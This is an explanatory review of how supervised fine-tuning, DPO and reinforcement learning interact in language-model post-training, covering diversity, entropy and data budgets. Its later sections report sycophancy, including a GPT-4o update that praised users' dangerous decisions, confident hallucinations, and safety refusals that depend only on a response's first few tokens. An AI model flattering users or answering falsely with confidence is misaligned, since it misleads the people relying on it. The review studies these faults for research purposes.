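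Reinforcement learning also made a known method more reliable, as the rise from 38.9% to 96.0% shows, but only when training used harder problems. When the researchers ran GRPO on more problems of 2 to 5 steps, the single-method models became slightly worse on the longer problems.

A further experiment chained several small problems so that each answer fed into the next. When the demonstrations included chains of two problems, reinforcement learning extended the model's ability to chains of three to five. Without any chains in the demonstrations, it produced no improvement, even though the model could solve the problems separately. Krishnamurthy and colleagues note that this conflicts with a 2025 study by Yuan and colleagues, in which reinforcement learning did teach a model to combine skills it had only used separately. The two studies used different tasks, and nobody has yet explained why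 their results differ.

### Rewards for partial success

A checker that scores only the final answer gives no reward for partial progress. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* tests how far this explains why reinforcement learning seems unable to add abilities the starting model lacks. The researchers trained models to produce an exact line from a film, with a reward of 1 for the whole line and 0 otherwise. A model that initially produced the line 3.5% of the time reached 99.9%. Another that began at 0.48% reached only 10%, and one that never produced it stayed at zero. After supervised examples raised the second model's rate to 14%, the same reinforcement learning raised it to 98.7%.

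The researchers then replaced the all-or-nothing reward with one based on how many edits separated the response from the line. This raised the model that had started at 0.48% to nearly 50% without supervised examples. On the AIME problem where the unmodified model had stalled at about 10%, they used another language model to award partial credit for five steps of the solution. Accuracy reached 92%, slightly above that of the model that had first learned the correct derivation.

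An uninformative reward can therefore cause what looks like a limit of reinforcement learning itself. But the researchers' claim that partial-credit rewards teach behaviour with almost no initial probability goes further than these two cases show. The model had solved the AIME problem 3.9% of the time before training. When the researchers first suppressed the correct answer until the model never gave it, partial credit improved the intermediate steps but accuracy remained at zero. The partial-credit reward also required someone to know the solution and break it into steps, so it supplied some of the same information as a demonstration.

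### Effects on the variety of solutions

*RL Squeezes, SFT Expands* (Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues, 2025) compared the solutions written by four kinds of model at each of three sizes: a pretrained model, one trained from it with reinforcement learning, one fine-tuned on R1's reasoning, and one given this fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. Each model wrote 256 responses to every problem in three mathematics competitions. The researchers grouped responses with similar text and counted the groups.

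Reinforcement learning sharply reduced the number of distinct wrong solutions, but also reduced the number of distinct correct ones. Supervised fine-tuning added correct solutions but left many wrong ones in place. This helps explain why developers often use supervised fine-tuning first and then use reinforcement learning to remove wrong solutions.

In another analysis, the researchers sorted sentences into 2,000 types and traced how solutions moved between them. Reinforcement learning concentrated the reasoning on a few types, so that frequency of use fell about 2.5 times as steeply from the most common type to the rarest. Supervised fine-tuning spread the reasoning more evenly across types.

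The reinforcement learning result is more convincing than the supervised fine-tuning result. A model that answers correctly more often has more correct responses to sort, which tends to produce more groups. This could inflate the figure for supervised fine-tuning, but it makes the decline under reinforcement learning more striking. The models also came from different developers and had different training data. The supervised fine-tuning consisted of copying long solutions from a much stronger model, so ordinary instruction tuning may not widen a model's range of solutions in the same way.

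### The same training on different models

If reinforcement learning mostly builds on abilities a model already has, the same training should give different results on different models. Several groups reported this in 2025 for Qwen and Llama. Gandhi and colleagues studied habits such as checking a step and backtracking after a mistake, and Matsutani and colleagues cite other studies in which reinforcement learning strengthened such habits only in models that already had them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that midtraining likely explains Qwen's advantage. They cite work by Wang and colleagues in which Llama models, after midtraining on structured reasoning, responded to reinforcement learning about as well as stronger Qwen models.

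Shao and colleagues found that random or even incorrect rewards could improve Qwen's mathematics scores, but other model families didn't benefit consistently. The rewards carried no useful information about which answers were right, so the improvement had to come from something already in the model. For instance, training made Qwen2.5-Math write out its reasoning as computer code more often.

The "Demystifying" experiments repeated this with rewards drawn at random between 0 and 1. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 100 mathematics prompts raised its scores, but training it on 10,000 varied chat prompts barely changed its score on one mathematics benchmark and lowered its score on another. Training an instruction-tuned OLMo 3 model on 100 mathematics prompts reduced its accuracy on grade-school problems from 86% to about 32%, while its scores on general knowledge and instruction following dropped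 only slightly.

The researchers explain that random rewards on a narrow set of prompts reinforce whatever the model already tends to do, which helps if its usual approach is good and harms it otherwise. The Qwen prompts differed in subject as well as number, so the effect of narrowness alone isn't certain. In any case, a gain on one Qwen model is weak evidence that a new reward or algorithm works, unless researchers also compare the new method with random rewards or try it on another model family.

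Earlier training also gave some protection against bad rewards. Training OLMo 3 with random rewards on a broad set of prompts eventually made its output much less predictable. This took longer when training started from the instruction-tuned model than from the pretrained one, and longest when it started from the model that had been through DPO.

### What carries over to human preferences

Nobody has run a comparable test for tone, honesty or refusal. Pass@k requires reliable judgements of hundreds or thousands of responses to each prompt, which is more than people can make. A reward model could score them all, but the highest score among a thousand responses may be one of the reward model's errors.

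In their survey of post-training, Zhao and colleagues separate methods that make new behaviour reachable from methods that improve behaviour a model can already reach. They usually place DPO and other preference training on fixed pairs in the second group, and say that supervised fine-tuning can do either. They think reinforcement learning on a model's own responses also mostly improves reachable behaviour, though strong guidance can sometimes make hard-to-reach responses reachable. This is a classification, not an experimental finding, but it agrees with most results from mathematics.

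For many preferences, selecting among the model's existing responses may be enough. An instruction-tuned model writes some replies that are polite, brief or frank about uncertainty, and preference training can make these more common. Deciding when to refuse resembles the choice between forward and backward solutions, since the model has to match a kind of reply it can already write to the right requests. If the demonstrations never included a refusal or an admission of ignorance, preference training would have few such replies to reinforce.

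A reward model's graded scores might also let preference training move a model further from its starting point than a checker's all-or-nothing reward would, much as partial credit did on the AIME problem. But the partial credit in that experiment was accurate, and a learned reward model's scores often aren't.

The loss of variety probably matters more here than in mathematics. One reliable method is enough to solve an equation, but people asking for a story or advice may want different replies, and a model that replies in only one style serves some of them badly.

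Frontier models in 2026 are far more capable than any model in these experiments, but their results alone can't show whether reinforcement learning created an ability or brought out one the model already had. To separate the effects of each training stage, developers would have to publish results on the same problems before and after it, with many attempts per problem, and disclose what the earlier training data contained.

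## How the amount and kind of instruction tuning change the result

The model that scores best after instruction tuning is not always the best starting point for reinforcement learning. More supervised training can raise a model's score while leaving less for reinforcement learning to improve, and a model that answers badly before reinforcement learning can still perform well after it. Most of the evidence again comes from mathematics problems with automatic checkers. The evidence on human preferences comes from OpenAI's work on InstructGPT, a 2023 study of how RLHF affects the variety of responses, and a study of how to divide a data budget.

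### InstructGPT's two supervised models

OpenAI trained InstructGPT's supervised baseline for 16 passes through the demonstrations, but gave the models that started PPO only 2 passes, with some pretraining text mixed in. The baseline began to overfit after one pass, when its loss on held-out demonstrations started to rise. Further passes still improved its reward model scores and human ratings, so the researchers chose the final version by reward model score. For the PPO starting models, they tried several learning rates and chose the one that gave low losses on both held-out demonstrations and held-out pretraining text, instead of selecting for answers people preferred.

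The evidence behind this choice is thin. The researchers ran PPO from models trained for one or two passes, with 0%, 10% or 50% pretraining text mixed in, and had people rate the results. Only the 10% mixture did noticeably better, and the researchers say the final models did not seem sensitive to these settings. They don't explain why the mixture helped, and they report no PPO run from a model trained for 16 passes. InstructGPT is therefore an early example of treating the two goals separately, but it doesn't show that the baseline would have been a worse starting point.

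### When a higher supervised score misleads

In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) tested the common assumption that a better supervised model leads to a better final model. They used more than a million GPU hours to train hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters, first on worked mathematics solutions and then with GRPO and an automatic checker. They measured each model's average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks before and after reinforcement learning.

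The experiments used the released chat versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral NeMo 12B, which were already instruction-tuned, and varied an extra round of supervised training on reasoning for these two. The third model, Qwen3 4B, had only been pretrained.

In one set of Llama runs, the score after supervised training explained 43% of the variation in the final score, a correlation of about 0.66. Models that scored higher after supervised training tended to have higher final scores, but there were many exceptions.

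Repeating the same examples caused some of those exceptions. On Mistral, extra passes over the data kept raising the score after supervised training, but the score after reinforcement learning stopped improving after two passes and was visibly worse with eight than with two. In another comparison, Llama models trained on varied, unrepeated examples scored 5% lower on MATH-500 before reinforcement learning than models trained on repeated ones, and 5.94% higher after it. Some of the repeated runs also used a higher learning rate, so repetition may not account for the whole difference.

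A little repetition helped, however. In most experiments, two passes over half the examples beat one pass over all of them, both before and after reinforcement learning. Repetition becomes a problem when training continues because the supervised score is still rising.

Training on short solutions also gave misleading early results. Models trained on the shortest examples improved faster than those trained on a random selection, which Kang and colleagues attribute to short solutions being closer to what the model already writes. But after reinforcement learning, the models trained on short solutions scored significantly lower than the others. Many methods for selecting training data favour simple or uniform examples, so they may be choosing data that improves results after instruction tuning but worsens them after reinforcement learning.

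In the Qwen3 experiments, every selection of examples substantially raised the score after supervised training. But only the longest solutions and a mixture of the 10,000 longest with the 10,000 shortest led to a better final score than reinforcement learning alone. The other selections made the final model significantly worse. Qwen3 may already have learned much of what these demonstrations could teach during pretraining, which would fit Zhang and colleagues' suggestion that midtraining explains why Qwen models respond so well to reinforcement learning. Kang and colleagues did not test that explanation.

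These mistakes are easy to make in a large company. According to Kang and colleagues, separate teams often handle supervised training and reinforcement learning, and each works to improve its own scores. If the final model performs poorly, it is hard to tell which stage caused the problem.

### Predicting the final result

Kang and colleagues looked for measurements they could use to identify a good starting model before running reinforcement learning. One was the loss on held-out solutions, which rises when a model starts to memorise its training examples. The other was pass@64, the share of problems a model solves at least once in 64 attempts.

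The table compares these with ordinary accuracy, using rank correlations. A correlation of 1 would mean that ranking the supervised models by a measurement gave exactly their final ranking after reinforcement learning.

| What differed between the supervised models | Model | Accuracy | Held-out loss | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of examples and passes | Llama 3 8B | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
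| Number of examples and passes | Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Selection of examples | Llama 3 8B | 0.69 | not applicable | 0.94 |
| Selection of examples | Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.70 | not applicable | 0.98 |

Held-out loss doesn't work for comparing different selections of examples, because a model usually has a lower loss on solutions that resemble its training data. Pass@64 avoids this problem. It also suits GRPO, which needs groups with both correct and incorrect answers, because a model produces such groups on problems it solves occasionally.

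Kang and colleagues suggest first discarding any model that has both lower accuracy and higher held-out loss than another, then ranking the rest by pass@k. Sampling 64 or more responses per problem takes a lot of compute, but each of their reinforcement learning runs took up to five days on eight GPUs.

Kang and colleagues' results support OpenAI's decision to choose PPO starting models by held-out loss, although they worked only on mathematics and did not test preference training. Held-out loss would be easier to use for preference training than Pass@64, because it needs only some demonstrations held back from training. Pass@64 needs a reliable way to recognise a good response, which is available for mathematics but not for most other requests.

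### Wrong reasoning in the right format

If a high supervised score isn't necessary, the demonstrations might not need to be correct. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) tested this in *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, using a pretrained 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model and GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. They sorted real mistakes from an early training run into six types, such as using the wrong operator or forgetting a step. A program then inserted one type of mistake into correct solutions and carried the wrong number through to the end.

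The researchers varied the type of mistake (six types), whether it came in the first or last equation, the share of corrupted solutions (ten levels from 10% to 100%), and whether the reasoning, the final answer, or both were wrong. This gave $6 \times 2 \times 10 \times 3 = 360$ corrupted training sets, plus one with no corruption. They fine-tuned a model on each set and then ran GRPO on the original problems with a checker.

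The supervised models' average pass@2 accuracy fell from 43.6% with no corruption to 13.8% when every solution was corrupted, and the worst model scored almost zero. GRPO then raised the average to about 60% at every level of corruption. The worst final model's pass@2 accuracy was only 1.83 points below that of the model that had started from correct solutions.

The most damaging training sets had correct reasoning followed by a wrong final answer. A model trained on these may only have to stop replacing the answer it has already worked out, which could partly explain the complete recovery. The corrupted solutions also kept the normal layout, and the pretrained model could already solve 22% of the problems in one attempt.

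Misra and colleagues then wrote three-line examples with almost none of the original content. Each asked for the sum of two random numbers and gave the answer in the same layout as the full solutions. In one version the sums were right, and in the other they were nonsense, such as 655 + 115 = 26.

| Supervised stage before GRPO | Accuracy after GRPO (pass@2) |
|---|---|
| None | 35.0% |
| About 6,900 correct GSM8K solutions | 60.7% |
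| Eight correct sums | 60.9% |
| Eight wrong sums | 69.3% |

Some of the 8-point advantage of wrong sums over correct ones is probably chance, since there is no obvious reason for it. The advantage of short examples over full solutions is better supported. The researchers tried sets of 8 to 256 sums, right and wrong, and 11 of the 12 sets led to a higher final score than any of the 361 sets of full solutions. Misra and colleagues suspect that training on thousands of full solutions ties the model too closely to one way of reasoning. But the sets of sums were far smaller, so the benefit could come from less training rather than from simpler examples.

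The 35% for GRPO alone reflects formatting as well as reasoning, because the checker accepted an answer only if it followed a particular marker, and this run's responses were badly formatted. With 32 attempts per problem, the same model reached 80.1%, less than 10 points behind the other starting points, so it could evidently solve most of the problems and present the answer properly some of the time. Eight examples of the layout made it do so much more reliably. This is a large practical gain, but the improvement in reasoning is smaller than the jump from 35% to 69% suggests.

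Misra and colleagues found almost no correlation between supervised and final accuracy, whereas Kang and colleagues found a moderate one. These results conflict less than they seem to, because nearly all the models that Misra and colleagues trained on full solutions finished within 2 points of one another, leaving little difference in final accuracy to predict. Their experiment also used one small model on one fairly easy dataset and ran GRPO until performance stopped improving. On harder problems, or with a shorter run, a poor start might lower final accuracy more.

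It seems reasonable for developers to spend less effort removing mistakes from machine-written demonstrations when a checker will later penalise wrong answers. Doing so is riskier for RLHF, because labellers and reward models miss some errors, and training would not discourage the ones they miss.

### Output entropy and the room left for improvement

A likely reason why long supervised training can hurt is that it makes the model's responses too predictable. Researchers measure this with output entropy. At each position $t$, the model gives every token $v$ in its vocabulary $V$ a probability, and the entropy is

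$$H_t = -\sum_{v \in V} \pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \log \pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The entropy is 0.69 if the model splits its probability equally between two tokens, and 0.06 if it gives one of them 99%. A model with very low entropy writes nearly the same response each time, so the responses in a group tend to all succeed or all fail, and GRPO has little to compare.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found a simple relationship between average entropy $H$ and performance $R$ during reinforcement learning:

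$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

$a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. As entropy falls during training, performance rises toward a ceiling of $b - a$, which it reaches at $H = 0$. A June blog post about the work, also titled *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025), reports experiments on 11 open models from four families, trained with three algorithms and no KL penalty. In the first 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, the models lost 73% of their entropy and made 76% of their eventual performance gains.

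The formula implies that a model with entropy $H$ can still gain $a(e^{H} - 1)$. This gain is $0.65a$ at an entropy of 0.5 but only $0.11a$ at 0.1, so a model that starts with very predictable responses would have about a sixth as much room to improve. This comparison holds only if $a$ and $b$ stay the same. The formula describes a training run, and a different supervised stage before it could change both constants as well as the starting entropy.

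Cui and colleagues also found that entropy falls when training raises the probability of tokens that were already likely, which was usually the case throughout their runs. They therefore proposed two methods, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, which restrain updates on the tokens where this effect is strongest. The *Recipe* page for these methods in verl, an open-source reinforcement learning library, lists an average gain over GRPO of 2.0% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.4% for a 32-billion-parameter one. Another reason to avoid very low entropy is that it limits the size of the updates that training can still make, according to theoretical work cited in *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective (2026)*.

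Later experiments suggest that entropy is a poor target in itself, because keeping more of it did not reliably improve accuracy. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compares several algorithms on math problems whose answers a checker verifies, using models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. One of the algorithms, GTPO, brought entropy close to zero early in training, yet its 7-billion-parameter model still solved 71.0% of MATH-500.

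KL-Cov had the best average accuracy at the larger size and Clip-Cov at the smaller one. But in the larger Clip-Cov run, accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps. Responses grew until they hit the length limit, and most no longer contained an answer in the required form. By then nearly every response was wrong, so there was little training signal to help the model recover.

Other studies disagree about whether entropy affects performance or only changes alongside it. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that some researchers try to prevent entropy from collapsing, while Agarwal and colleagues improved performance by deliberately reducing it. Both can be right, because reducing entropy is harmless if the model stops writing wrong answers but harmful if it stops using an uncommon method that works. That may be why pass@64 is a good predictor, as it counts only variety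 that leads to correct answers.

Low entropy can have other drawbacks. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that models with more severe entropy collapse were worse calibrated, meaning their confidence was a worse guide to whether they were right.

### Variety after each stage of RLHF

The entropy experiments used checkers, but earlier work had measured a similar loss of variety in RLHF. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, compared supervised models with RLHF models trained from them. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarise Reddit posts, fitted a reward model to about 64,000 human comparisons, and ran PPO with a KL penalty. For instruction following, they used models that another group had trained from the same LLaMA model in much the same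 way.

"Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity" sampled 16 responses to each of 500 prompts and measured how many different word sequences the responses contained, how similar their meanings were, and how often they contradicted rather than agreed with one another. RLHF substantially reduced the variety of responses to the same prompt. It also made responses to different prompts more alike on some measures, but this effect was smaller.

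RLHF also improved the responses. GPT-4, used in place of human evaluators, judged them better than the supervised model's, and RLHF generalized better to unfamiliar inputs, such as news articles for a model trained on Reddit posts. Developers may therefore accept some loss of variety in exchange for better answers.

*Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* separates the variety of a model's next-token predictions from the variety of its complete responses, and finds that supervised and reward-based training affect the two differently. Measuring only average entropy may therefore miss part of what each stage changes. Kirk and colleagues did not vary the amount of supervised training, so it remains unknown whether a more varied starting model would produce a more varied assistant after RLHF.

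### Supervised training that keeps more of the original spread

Ordinary supervised fine-tuning gives every token in a demonstration the same weight, so it pushes hardest on tokens that the model finds improbable. Several methods from 2026 give each token its own weight $m_t$ instead:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t} m_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

One of these, DFT, sets $m_t$ to the model's current probability for the token. Training then concentrates on tokens the model already gives high probability, which should disturb its existing knowledge less. But $m_t$ changes during training, so a token that starts out likely gets a large weight, becomes more likely, and then gets an even larger weight.

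*PriFT* (Wang, Salzmann and colleagues, 2026) found that, on medical questions, DFT quickly pushed the probabilities of the tokens the model had first ranked highest towards one, and those of the tokens it had ranked lowest towards zero.

PriFT breaks the loop by computing each token's weight with a frozen copy of the model, made before fine-tuning. The simpler version, PriFT-prob, uses the frozen model's probability for each token as its weight, so a token with a probability of 0.6 counts 60 times as much as one with 0.01. This can give too much weight to words that are nearly certain in context.

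The other version, PriFT-mass, either keeps a token at full weight or drops it. It adds up the frozen model's probabilities for the target token and every token no more likely than the target, and keeps the target if the total is at least 0.5. Suppose the frozen model gives three possible tokens probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. PriFT-mass keeps a target token with 0.35, because its total is 0.60, and drops one with 0.25. The most likely token always stays, even if its probability is low.

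Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the pretrained Qwen3 8B on 100,000 mathematics solutions with each method, then ran DAPO, the GRPO variant, with the same settings. They averaged the scores over five mathematics benchmarks, with 16 attempts at each problem.

| Supervised method | Accuracy before RL | Accuracy after RL | Pass@16 before RL | Pass@16 after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9 | not given | 66.4 | not given |
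| Ordinary fine-tuning | 23.2 | 42.7 | 55.0 | 70.2 |
| DFT | 36.4 | 39.6 | 57.4 | 59.4 |
| PriFT-prob | 36.7 | 46.2 | 63.8 | 70.2 |
| PriFT-mass | 39.2 | 47.7 | 65.6 | 67.6 |

DFT was 13 points ahead of ordinary fine-tuning before reinforcement learning and 3 points behind after it, so a team that chose between them by supervised accuracy would have picked the worse starting model. Choosing by pass@16 would have led to the same mistake, since DFT was slightly ahead on that too. The predictor that worked for Kang and colleagues can therefore fail, at least with fewer attempts.

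Low entropy seems to explain DFT's small gain better. In a separate test on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DFT left a large share of tokens with almost no entropy, while both versions of PriFT kept a wider spread of entropy across tokens.

PriFT gave the best final accuracy, although ordinary fine-tuning did just as well on pass@16. The table has no run that started reinforcement learning from the pretrained model. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered that model's accuracy and pass@16, and even PriFT slightly lowered its pass@16, so it is unclear how much any of these supervised stages helped.

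PriFT may also be less suitable for turning a pretrained model into an assistant. Wang and colleagues say that PriFT-prob works best when the demonstrations are already fairly probable under the pretrained model. Much of what instruction tuning teaches, including how to open a reply and when to stop, is improbable under that model. A method that gives improbable tokens little weight could be slow to teach these behaviors, though nobody seems to have tested this.

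### Which checkpoint developers choose

Meta kept supervised tuning light when it trained Llama 4 in 2025. Kang and colleagues say Meta was concerned that too much supervised training may constrain the reinforcement learning that follows. They also cite Meta's work as an example of alternating between supervised training and reinforcement learning.

The Allen Institute put a DPO stage between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in Tülu 3 and Olmo 3. Kang and colleagues say this stage is optional and corrects or strengthens particular behaviours, such as following precise instructions. It can also make correct answers more common, as it did in the larger Olmo chat model. Reinforcement learning should then have more groups with both right and wrong answers.

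That could help explain why Olmo 3 favors the DPO checkpoint overall, though not on every benchmark. DPO can make a model's responses less varied as well as better, so a higher score after DPO doesn't guarantee a better starting point for RL either.

### Dividing a data budget

Developers also have to decide how many demonstrations and how many comparisons to collect. In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) ran more than 1,000 fine-tuning experiments on this question, mainly with pretrained versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They split budgets of up to 20,000 examples between demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning and comparisons for DPO, with demonstrations making up 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of each budget. The four tasks were summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful answers, following precise instructions and solving grade-school mathematics problems.

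With fewer than 1,000 examples, using only demonstrations worked best. With more examples, a larger share of comparisons usually gave better results. On three of the four tasks, 5,000 examples with one-quarter demonstrations did about as well as 20,000 with three-quarters demonstrations. InstructGPT's split was close to one-quarter demonstrations, while Meta collected about 50 comparisons for every demonstration for Llama 2.

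Training without any demonstrations hurt performance, most clearly in mathematics. With a fixed total of 10,000 examples for Llama 3.1 8B, using a tenth or less of them as demonstrations raised scores on analytical tests such as GSM8K by 15% to 20% over direct preference optimization (DPO) alone. The ability to follow precise instructions improved more gradually.

Raghavendra and colleagues read 50 of the mathematics responses to find out why. The pretrained model often gave a one-word answer even when told to work step by step. DPO alone encouraged some step-by-step work but, unlike a small supervised stage, did not teach the required format. Lowering $\beta$, which lets DPO move the model further from the pretrained one, helped slightly. This fits the explanation that staying close to the pretrained model kept the answers short.

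The best split between demonstrations and comparisons also depends on their prices. Raghavendra and colleagues paid \$0.0023 for each demonstration written by GPT-4o and \$0.0011 for each comparison it judged. For human work, they cite estimates of \$0.50 to \$1.00 per demonstration and \$0.67 per comparison. At prices like these, it made sense to spend most of a large budget on comparisons after a small supervised stage. Spending a larger share on demonstrations made sense only when the budget was small or demonstrations were much cheaper than comparisons.

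These ratios may not carry over to full RLHF. The experiments used models under 10 billion parameters, trained them for one task at a time, and relied on DPO and a similar method instead of reinforcement learning. GPT-4o judged the summaries and helpful answers. The prices also leave out the cost of making a model competent enough to write responses worth comparing. Raghavendra and colleagues avoided that cost by using existing datasets and a strong commercial model.

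## Faults and dispositions that pass through preference training

Preference training begins with a model that already has faults. It can remove a fault only if the model sometimes responds without it and the scorers, whether people or a reward model, rate those responses higher. A fault that the scorers can't detect stays in the model, and one that raises the score becomes more common.

Researchers have studied two of these faults in models trained with RLHF: agreeing too readily with users and refusing only superficially. The evidence for the other faults comes from models trained with DPO, with automatic checks, or with supervised training alone.

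### False statements learned from demonstrations

A demonstration may contain a fact that the model never learned in pretraining. Imitating that demonstration trains the model to answer confidently even when it has not learned the answer.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, measured the harm this does. They used a pretrained Google model, PaLM 2, and short factual questions, such as where a town is located. For each question they collected 170 answers, using ten few-shot prompts. They counted a fact as unknown if every answer was wrong, which happened for 36% of the questions. They then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size, some of which contained only one category of fact. The table compares the best checkpoint with the model after 50 passes through the data.

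| Facts in the training set | Accuracy on all test questions, best checkpoint and after 50 passes | Accuracy on facts the pretrained model reliably knew, best checkpoint and after 50 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Reliably known | 40.5%, 40.0% | 98.7%, 98.4% |
| Sometimes answered correctly | 43.6%, 43.2% | 98.4%, 97.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5%, 25.8% | 95.6%, 55.8% |

The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than familiar ones. It usually performed best after 5 to 10 passes through the training data, when it had learned few of the unknown facts, and leaving those facts out of a mixed training set made almost no difference to its performance at that point. But after 50 passes on unknown facts alone, the model gave wrong answers to almost half the questions it had once answered reliably.

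A simple formula fitted the results from the mixed sets well:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

Here $|D|$ is the size of the training set, and the two $N$s are the numbers of known and unknown examples the model has learned so far. If half the set is unknown, accuracy is about 41% when the model has learned only the known half and about 36% when it has learned both halves.

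*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reviews two explanations for these hallucinations. The first is that learning a new fact can raise the probability of its answer in unrelated contexts. The second is that fine-tuned models tend to answer unfamiliar questions the way unfamiliar questions were answered in their training examples. This second explanation suggests that when demonstrations cover subjects the model doesn't know, their answers should admit ignorance.

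It is unclear how much preference training later corrects this. Gekhman and colleagues tested only supervised training and left DPO to future work. Preference training is unlikely to supply the missing facts, because a model that gets a question wrong 170 times in a row will rarely sample the right answer. It could lead the model to admit ignorance more often, if the model already does so sometimes and labellers prefer this to a confident, made-up answer. Labellers who can't check the answer may well prefer the made-up one.

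It is therefore better to address this fault in the starting model, by stopping supervised training early or removing from the demonstrations any facts the model doesn't know. Removing those facts reduced the damage from long training without lowering accuracy. OpenAI trained InstructGPT's PPO starting models for two passes and the baseline for 16. The shorter training probably carried less risk of this fault, although the researchers chose it for other reasons.

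### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is the tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear, for example by endorsing a mistaken opinion or dropping a correct answer when the user doubts it. Both instruction tuning and preference training can increase it. In 2023, Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that instruction tuning and greater model size each made PaLM models more sycophantic on questions of opinion. In 2022, Perez and colleagues at Anthropic found that RLHF made models more likely to repeat a user's preferred answer.

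RLHF encourages sycophancy because people sometimes reward agreement. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic examined the company's preference data and found that both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic response to a truthful one.

Even a slight bias in labellers' preferences can have a large effect. Suppose a starting model is equally likely to agree with a user's mistake or correct it, and labellers choose the agreeing response 55% of the time. In the Bradley-Terry model, that response scores higher by $\ln(0.55/0.45)$, or about 0.20. With InstructGPT's penalty weight of 0.02, the optimal model would be $e^{0.20/0.02}$, or more than 20,000, times as likely to agree as to correct the mistake. Real training moves towards this optimum but stops well short of it.

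In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had led GPT-4o to praise users' dangerous decisions. The company blamed an additional reward signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, for weakening the main reward signal.

Sycophancy remained common in later tests. SycEval, a 2025 benchmark from Stanford University, recorded sycophantic answers in 58% of its mathematical and medical tests of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini models. BrokenMath, which presents false mathematical claims, recorded a rate of 29% for the best model it tested. But developers can reduce the problem. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 70% to 85% lower than its predecessor on sycophancy and on encouraging users' delusions, though this figure doesn't show which stage of training caused the drop.

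Jerry Wei and colleagues reduced sycophancy by fine-tuning on a small set of machine-written examples in which the model disagrees with a user's incorrect statement. Improving a starting model this way takes little effort, but RLHF could undo the improvement if the preference comparisons still favour agreement. The preference data and reward model therefore matter more for this fault than the demonstrations.

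### Skills lost in the supervised stage

Supervised training can also damage skills the model already had. In *CantoneseLLM v2*, Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) adapted two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 30 billion parameters, to reason in Cantonese. They continued pretraining on text in Cantonese and about Hong Kong, then made the models follow instructions by adding the difference between the weights of Alibaba's chat and pretrained versions. Supervised training on 74,865 examples then harmed both models' reasoning.

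The researchers had removed the reasoning from a quarter of the smaller model's training examples so that it could also answer without reasoning. But when they sampled four responses to each of 60,850 prompts, 64.5% of the smaller model's responses contained no reasoning, compared with 13.2% for the larger model. The smaller model readily learned to leave the reasoning section empty because an empty section is very easy to predict.

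Training on short translated examples had taught the larger model to reason too briefly, cutting its reasoning to about a tenth of its previous length on a set of test prompts. But on a benchmark of knowledge about Hong Kong and Cantonese, it often found the right answer and then repeated expressions of doubt until it ran out of space, and 24.9% of its responses reached the length limit.

| Average score on the benchmark | 8 billion parameters | 30 billion parameters |
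|---|---|---|
| Before supervised training | 69.51 | 74.36 |
| After supervised training | 48.99 | 61.90 |
| After DPO | 59.18 | 64.17 |

Cheng and colleagues used DPO to restore the missing reasoning. Gemini 3.5 Flash, another AI model, scored four responses to each prompt, and the researchers built the preference pairs from those scores without human labels. The smaller model still reasoned in about a third of its responses. If that rate were the same for every prompt, 83% of the groups of four would include at least one response with reasoning that could serve as the preferred one.

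After DPO, the smaller model reasoned on all eight test prompts, and its benchmark score recovered 10.19 of the 20.52 points it had lost. But the selection rules favoured longer responses, and DPO reduced the proportion of benchmark answers that gave only the requested letter from 70% to 10%. The scoring program could misread the longer answers, so some of the remaining loss may be due to their format.

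Reinforcement learning with automatic checks then brought the larger model back to 73.16, but the smaller one didn't recover fully. The checks gave no reward to responses with an empty reasoning section and reduced the reward for reasoning in the wrong language.

Preventing the fault seems to take less compute than repairing it. Supervised training of the smaller model took 47 GPU-hours, while DPO and reinforcement learning together took 455. Only part of those 455 hours went to repair, because the later stages also taught the models to reason in Cantonese. Even so, briefly testing the supervised model's reasoning and then repeating the supervised training with fewer empty examples would have taken little compute.

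### Refusals that depend on the first few words

Preference training can also suppress a behaviour while leaving most of what produces it unchanged. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, measured how much the predictions of the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B differed from those of their pretrained base models at each position of a harmful answer. The difference was much larger over the first few tokens than later. On a test set of 330 harmful requests, 96.1% of the Llama chat model's responses opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Lin and colleagues had also found the largest changes near the start of responses, but for ordinary requests.

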